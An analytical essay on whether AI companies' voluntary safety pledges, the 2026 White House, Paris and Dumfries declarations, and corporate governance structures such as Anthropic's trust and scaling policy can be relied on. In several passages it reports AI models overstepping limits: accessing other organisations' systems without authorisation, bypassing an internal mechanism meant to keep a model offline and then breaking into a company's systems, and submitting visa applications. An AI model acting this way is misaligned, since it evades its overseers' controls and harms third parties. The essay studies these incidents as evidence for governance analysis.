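The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, looked at such changes for its AI Safety Index of July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They relied mainly on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and also used a survey that five of the companies completed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond.

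Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic did this by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. These four companies also ranked highest, so a foreign government could not have protected itself by trusting only the companies with the best grades. The other companies may have had fewer commitments to weaken.

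The main objection to the index is that its reviewers were not neutral. The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. This is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, since a less worried panel might have given Bs for the same evidence. The objection matters less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

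Mistral had a different complaint. It publishes its models' weights, so customers decide how to adapt and use the models and which safety controls to add. It told Axios that the index penalises this approach, and that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint is fair for indicators that assume a company can control how people use its model. But this offers little reassurance to a foreign government, because a company cannot take back published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

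Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, also noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI once broadly prohibited military work but now seek it. A rival state could find that change more alarming than any grade.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

In the autumn of 2026 many of the same companies signed three new declarations.

| Declaration | Who made the promises | Deadline | Penalty for a breach |
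|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September | Six companies; President Trump also signed | None at first; the companies later agreed to dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | None announced |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | None | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December | Several AI developers | None announced | None announced |

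President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment at the White House on 29 September. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The Joint Commitment is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". It followed several incidents in which AI models reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

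Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as they should, during both training and use.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes the problems they find.

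The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording would still allow a model to hack a foreign ministry if the company or its government wanted it to. By contrast, the signatories of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord promised not to help governments attack innocent citizens and enterprises.

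The auditor's task is similarly narrow. It has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The auditor can therefore approve controls that perfectly enforce a lenient limit. The companies also made no promise to refrain from building or releasing any kind of model, so the Joint Commitment is weaker on that point than the Seoul commitments. Five of the six companies had signed the Seoul commitments by the time of that summit, and Nvidia signed later.

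The signatories wanted to give the companies, their customers and the public confidence in the technology, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). That list does not include foreign governments. The auditors report to the board, and the companies did not promise to publish the findings, so the public would have to trust a process it cannot see. A year before the accord, Wang and colleagues had identified the same flaw in the 2023 commitments.

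The companies dropped the 2023 clause under which their promises would lapse once regulation took effect. They agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required them. But they did not commit to a minimum period or promise notice before withdrawing.

Trump's signature does not turn the companies' promises into a state pledge. A president can bind a country with a public declaration, as the International Court of Justice found in 1974 in a case about French nuclear tests, but only to something clear and specific that the president intends the country to do. All the duties in the Joint Commitment fall on the companies. Its opening statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" suggests that the government did not intend to take responsibility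 for them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Signatories and officials disagreed about how much they had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

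Outside opinion was divided too. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

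As Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the companies that signed already had several of the promised practices in place. A company could therefore satisfy much of the Joint Commitment without changing what it does. The existing practices had not always worked. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

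### What has happened since the White House signing

The White House assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

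The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but did not say how they would respond to these failures. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. If the system works, it will help the American government judge whether companies are keeping their promises. Rival governments will not get this information, and may worry that a defence official is collecting reports of security flaws.

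In early December the six companies agreed to their first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene the board committee that will review compliance. The list of companies names SpaceX in place of xAI.

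These dates are an improvement on 2023, when the companies set none. If the companies announce their auditors, outsiders should be able to tell in January whether each has hired one. But the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the deadlines they have set remain voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

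### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the same text in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, and others can still join. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

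The signatories promised to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This is the most useful promise in the text for a foreign government because it would make companies' test results comparable. However, the signatories can decide which findings are sensitive, and the text describes only what the repository "could" contain.

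The text also commits all the signatories to strict compliance with "safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. Presidents, companies and campaigners all make this commitment as "we", although governments would enforce the standards and companies would have to follow them. If a company ignored a standard, it is unclear whether the French government, for example, would also have broken a promise.

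It is also unclear which authorities the promise refers to. If it means those of a company's home state, the promise depends on that state having standards. The United States, home to Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI, did not sign and had just chosen self-regulation. Of the ten companies, only Cohere, from Canada, and Mistral, from France, had home states that also signed. A government that relies on a company only if its home state backs the promise would have little reason to rely on the other eight.

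*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to have mechanisms for shutting systems down. According to the article, the French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The Paris Call contains no deadlines or common risk limits, although the signatories promise "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

Governments appear to regard the Paris declaration as a political text. The Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement" in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée filed its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) under press releases. Those labels do not settle its legal status, but under the International Law Commission's principles, any doubt about a declaration's scope favours the state that made it, and there is plenty of doubt here. Britain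 wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), so governments may yet agree on something firmer.

### The Dumfries House Principles

AI companies did not address their latest promises to any particular state. King Charles III invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn of 2026, and after two months of negotiation several developers signed ten principles. LaCasse reports that the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text. Although the king is a head of state, he acted as host and promised nothing on Britain's behalf. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

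The companies promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to ensure that humans stay in control. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. Most people would agree with these principles, but a foreign government could not easily show that a company had broken one. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies known to have signed all three declarations, had both disclosed earlier in 2026 that their models had gone beyond their test environments. Either these incidents fell short of the promise to keep humans in control, or the promise is loose enough to allow them.

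## Whether a promise outlasts the staff and owners who made it

The declarations of autumn 2026 are so recent that few of the people behind them have had time to leave. A foreign government that holds back its own AI programme for five years cannot count on those people staying that long. A promise can fail when the people responsible for it leave, when someone buys or restructures the company, or when the same leaders stay but change the terms.

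States change leaders too, but a treaty still binds a state after the ministers who signed it leave office. Similarly, a company remains the same legal person when its chief executive leaves, so its contracts and debts remain in force. Its published policies, however, last only as long as the new management chooses to keep them.

### When the responsible staff leave

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It set the team a four-year goal and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

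OpenAI's promise was precise for a company commitment, since it named a share, a purpose and a period. But only OpenAI knew the total, and the wording let it reduce the team's share without breaking the promise. If "secured to date" meant the total as of July 2023 and the team used its share evenly, it would get 5% of that total each year. If OpenAI's computing power then doubled every year, the team's share would fall to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

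Four months later OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. A staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back within four days, and most of the directors responsible for the dismissal then left the board (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Sutskever also lost his board seat and left the company in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other groups.

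Former employees told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing 20%. When US senators asked that summer whether the promise still stood, Altman replied publicly that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This kept the 20% figure but changed its purpose, because safety efforts across a whole company can include testing and filtering products already on sale, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway.

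If the former employees are right, Sutskever and Leike's departures did not cause the shortfall in computing power, because it began while they were still at OpenAI. But the two had the rank and the motive to keep asking for the computing power, and nobody outside the company had a right to demand it.

Under a treaty, outsiders continue to ask a state for what it promised after the responsible officials leave. If the head of a country's national authority for chemical weapons resigns, the country's annual declaration is still due, and the OPCW will still expect it. This does not make a state keep its word. In 1994, under Boris Yeltsin, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later under Vladimir Putin. Ukraine could accuse Russia of breaking its own promise even though Yeltsin had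 signed it, but the accusation did not get Crimea back.

### When the company changes hands

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders said they had sold on the condition that nobody would use their technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board, but never named its members. Neither side has published the contract. The founders were best placed to enforce the condition, but after the sale they worked for Google.

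Google made a wider pledge four years later. It had joined Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

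In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which made it hard to tell what technology the 2014 condition still covered. About 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 objecting to Google's military contracts. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who had publicly described the 2014 condition, co-wrote the post explaining the change. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security. That July Google won one of the US defence awards of up to $200 million. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff.

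DeepMind's sale to Google explains only part of why the pledge ended. The sale gave Google the power to decide, but Google used that power 11 years later, with the support of Demis Hassabis, a founder who had wanted the restriction. Hassabis was still in charge when the pledge ended, so a rival state could not have relied on his presence to preserve it.

Twitter signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and in June 2022 it signed a stricter version that covered advertising, fake accounts and researchers' access to data. Elon Musk bought the company that October and soon dismissed about half the staff. Twitter left the code in May 2023. This broke no rule, because the code was voluntary.

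The EU had a law that could replace the code Twitter had left. The Digital Services Act, which sets duties for the largest online platforms, applied to Twitter from 25 August 2023, whoever owned it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million over its misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The code had also covered the last two. The EU could do this because X wanted to keep its European users. A rival state where an AI company has no customers would have no such power over the company's new owner.

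The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), explains that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing Elon Musk's high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the platform. A company with conventional duties to its shareholders can therefore lose control of its promises if someone offers enough money.

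For a state, the closest equivalent to being sold is breaking up. The Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991 and ceased to exist that December, leaving the weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 all four signed a protocol taking on the Soviet obligations. The treaty took effect only in December 1994, after Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States therefore waited three years to secure the successors' promises, and it had not yet carried out its own side of the treaty. Blackwater changed its name, managers and owners within a few years, and its customers got no comparable chance to have its promises renewed.

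Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy helps when a government's aims may change, because each exchange gives fresh evidence of its current aims. A company could similarly promise that any new chief executive or controlling owner would publicly confirm or reject its commitments within 30 days. That promise would not bind the newcomer, but a foreign government would have early warning if the newcomer stayed silent.

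Even a small chance that a change of control will end the promise matters. If control has a 10% chance of changing hands each year, and the new controllers have a one-in-four chance of dropping the promise, the yearly risk from this cause alone is 2.5%. A rival can tolerate only about 2.1% when betrayal does nine times as much harm as success does good.

### When one owner can change the terms

Ukraine came to depend on Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which never changed hands. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for access to Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. Musk announced within hours that the service was active. The Ukrainian army soon relied on it to communicate at the front and fly drones, although SpaceX had made no firm promise about where the service would work or for how long.

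Later that year Musk refused a request to enable coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, arguing that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could no longer pay for the service. CNN revealed this in mid-October, and Musk reversed the position within days. In February 2023 the company said it had restricted the use of Starlink for controlling drones. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

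Some of these decisions may have been wise, and some later ones helped Ukraine. In early 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian troops from using terminals they had obtained illicitly. But Ukraine could not predict the company's decisions, because they depended on one person's judgment of a war that person's country was not fighting. States also change the terms of their help. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, and Ukraine and its European allies lobbied to restore it. Others can put pressure on a government through its embassies, legislature and allies, but a privately controlled company may have none of these.

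A contract improved Ukraine's position somewhat. In June 2023 the Pentagon said it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, so SpaceX now owed the service to the US government. But Ukraine depended on that government to enforce the terms.

### Devices meant to bind successors

Lawyers have designed several ways to make a company's purpose outlast the people who chose it. Each can be undone, but who has the power to undo it depends on the arrangement.

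| Device | How it works | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns | Shareholders, normally by majority vote |
| Trust that elects directors | Trustees with no financial stake choose some or all of the board | Whoever the trust agreement and company charter name |
| Special share | One share carries a veto or a fixed portion of the votes | Its holder, or an event that ends its rights |
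| Conditions set by an attorney general | The company signs terms in return for approval of a restructuring | The attorney general and the company together |
| Contract that survives a sale | The new owner inherits duties to the other party | The parties to the contract |

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. This form addresses the problem in Gadinis's Twitter example, since the directors of such a company may consider more than the price when they receive an offer to buy it. It does less to stop them from abandoning a promise. When Anthropic created its trust, it explained that the form makes it legal for directors to balance public interests against profit, but does not make them directly accountable to the public. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.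 For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A foreign government could in principle buy enough shares to sue, but the court would normally defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest.

This corporate form has little track record at such a scale. Listed companies that use it, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in the same Associated Press story as Gadinis, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", which is also when a rival state would need the promise to hold.

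A promise written into a contract can outlast an owner's willingness to keep it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board that would choose its own successors. The arrangement was still in force 21 years later, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream in the territories, and the board sued Unilever.

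The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried (2026) studied this dispute as a warning for AI companies. He finds that Ben & Jerry's is the only earlier case of guardians who appoint themselves and can override investors, and concludes that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of these disputes, so his judgment is not wholly detached. For a foreign government, the more worrying point is that Unilever escaped the contract without cancelling it, by moving the disputed business out of its reach. An AI company could try the same by transferring a model to another firm.

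OpenAI accepted conditions from public officials when it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The corporation is under a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of its shares. The restructuring plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the corporation. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

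This goes further than most company policies because OpenAI cannot rewrite it alone. Its weakness is that many directors sit on both boards, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Under OpenAI's internal rules, the chief executive or a deputy normally decides whether a model is safe to release, so the committee would have to overrule Altman to block a release. OpenAI's directors tried to overrule him in 2023, on a different matter, and most of them lost their seats.

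The memorandum could also change. Fried told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. Both attorneys general are elected, so the officials who negotiated the terms will also leave. A rival state could not object to the changes because it was not a party to the agreement.

Fan and Nguyen compare the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and argue that corporate law should require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. A new owner could not then abolish the committee, but could replace its members unless the law also protected them.

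### How Anthropic's structure would work

Anthropic combined several of these devices before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
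| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' share decides the other three. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shares. The share ends only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If three were left, two of them could presumably still direct 50.1% of the general vote.

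The founders would keep this control after giving away most of their wealth. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own about a tenth of Anthropic. Their stake would fall to about 2% once they gave away the 80% of their wealth they have pledged. They would then gain less from a profitable breach of a safety promise, but also lose less if the breach damaged the company.

#### A sale, or the founders' departure

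This structure would make a takeover like Twitter's difficult. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a merger needs the approval of the board and a majority of the votes, so a buyer would have to win over both the founders and the directors, most of whom the trust chooses. An outsider could not get control by buying shares on the stock exchange.

Anthropic also plans for its founders' departure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it is suited to good governance and not specifically to AI safety. In October 2026 the trustees were a health-charity executive, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker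 that this was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

#### A change to the structure

Outsiders have worried about the trust's permanence since Anthropic announced it in 2023. The trust's own lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked. Fried defends the override as a sensible "kill switch" in case the guardians go wrong, as at Ben & Jerry's.

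Investors, the people most likely to want a profitable model released, could thus end the arrangement meant to restrain them. But outsiders could not see exactly how. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter in early October, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The public listing shifted some of this power to the founders. In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they would get extra votes for the first time, partly as protection against outside shareholders. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker notes that a sudden change is unlikely because changes need substantial agreement from several parties. But Anthropic's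 structure changed enough between July and October that a foreign government would have had to study it again.

#### A change to a safety commitment

Anthropic could change a safety commitment without altering any of these shares. The versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy published through 2025 let the board approve changes after consulting the trust, without needing the agreement of shareholders or trustees. The trust had existed for more than two years when Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development.

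*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, reports that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from the Swiss magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but on Popular AI's account it would have to do so mainly through the directors it appoints. Frazier could not find any explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

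The trust may also lack its board majority when it needs it. As of early October, one of its four seats had been empty since May, according to loops, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so during those months the shareholders' three directors could have weakened a safety policy even if every director chosen by the trust had voted against it. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

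Anthropic also warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. On that reading, its commitment to slow down is at most conditional, and a better structure would not change that.

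Going public does give foreign governments better warning. A listed American company must normally announce the departure of a director or top executive, a change of control or an amendment to its charter within four business days. Rewriting a safety policy does not automatically trigger that rule, but California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, with reasons, within 30 days. A rival government might therefore learn within a week that an Anthropic director had resigned, but wait a month to learn that the company had weakened the promise the government was relying on.

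## Whether a promise survives competition and the pursuit of profit

A company can drop a promise because its rivals never made one, even if its owners, directors and structure stay the same. Suppose a company holds back a dangerous model and loses revenue, staff and its place in the market, while its competitors release similar models. The world is hardly safer, since anyone who wants the dangerous capability can get it elsewhere. The company's managers may sincerely come to believe that the sacrifice serves no purpose.

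States face the same pressure, but they can ask a rival for a matching promise and write both into a treaty. A company cannot pass a law that binds its competitors, and antitrust law may stop it from making an agreement with them. On this argument, no company can keep a costly promise that its rivals have not made. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best test of this argument, because Anthropic made its promise early, published every version and explained the changes.

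### The promise of 2023 and its removal

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy this way. Under this policy, Anthropic would have to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards.

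Under the policy's if-then rules, a model that reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, triggered a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

The rules took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for some models. The ASL-3 measures included classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In a post explaining its later rewrite of the rules, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost.

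Anthropic had also been loosening the policy. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six in October 2024, after missing one deadline by three days. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic later said the old promise had applied regardless of what other developers did, but from October 2024 a footnote had let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

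Anthropic removed the promise to pause on 24 February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it separated the measures it planned to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommended for the whole industry. It wrote of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 protections against biological weapons, but it only recommended that a developer whose models could automate research should first show that even a powerful state could not steal or misuse those models.

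In place of the old promise, Anthropic agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.
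- Governments had acted slowly and had come to put competitiveness first.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

All three stemmed from what Anthropic called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

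### What Anthropic now promises about its competitors

Appendix A of the policy makes some commitments conditional on what Anthropic's competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
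| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can | Does not apply if even one such competitor lacks strong safeguards |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Does not necessarily involve any delay |

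The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. Under the July version, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

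In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. That sounds close to the second test, but Anthropic decides whether a model has passed it.

Appendix A contains no promise to delay if several companies have highly capable models and at least one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic said it was preparing for this situation, and it may well be the most likely one. Amodei has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, so Anthropic is unlikely to have a long lead. If it had five competitors and each had an 80% chance of proving that its safeguards were strong, the chance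 that all five would do so would be about 33%.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks its competitors already create, it must still publish what it knows about them, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to alert governments. If that argument plays a major role, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which the chief executive and one other officer normally approve alone. This gives the trust a veto, but the policy does not state a level of risk at which the trust should use it.

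A foreign government whose AI companies were close to the frontier could help bring the second promise into effect by making those companies adopt strong safeguards and prove that they had. That would remove one reason for Anthropic not to be bound. Company promises rarely offer this kind of reciprocity, but the government could not make other countries' companies do the same.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as its current policy. It was the eighth revision in less than three years, though many of the changes were small. Anthropic has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. A government that had relied on the 2023 promise would therefore have had no notice, whereas a state must give 90 days' notice before leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention.

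### The dispute over the rewrite

Critics of the rewrite argue that a promise is worth something only if it is kept once it becomes inconvenient, and that Anthropic withdrew this one as that moment approached. The dates support them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own.

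Competition did not surprise Anthropic. By its own account, it expected in 2023 that it might be unable to achieve some later safeguards alone, and it hoped that governments would be helping by then, but it did not make its pause commitment conditional on their help. The commitment probably won it goodwill from staff, customers and officials. Anthropic was not fined for withdrawing it, and nine months later investors bought the company's shares on the stock market. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also weakened their pause commitments, so the problem seems to lie more in this kind of promise than in one company's character.

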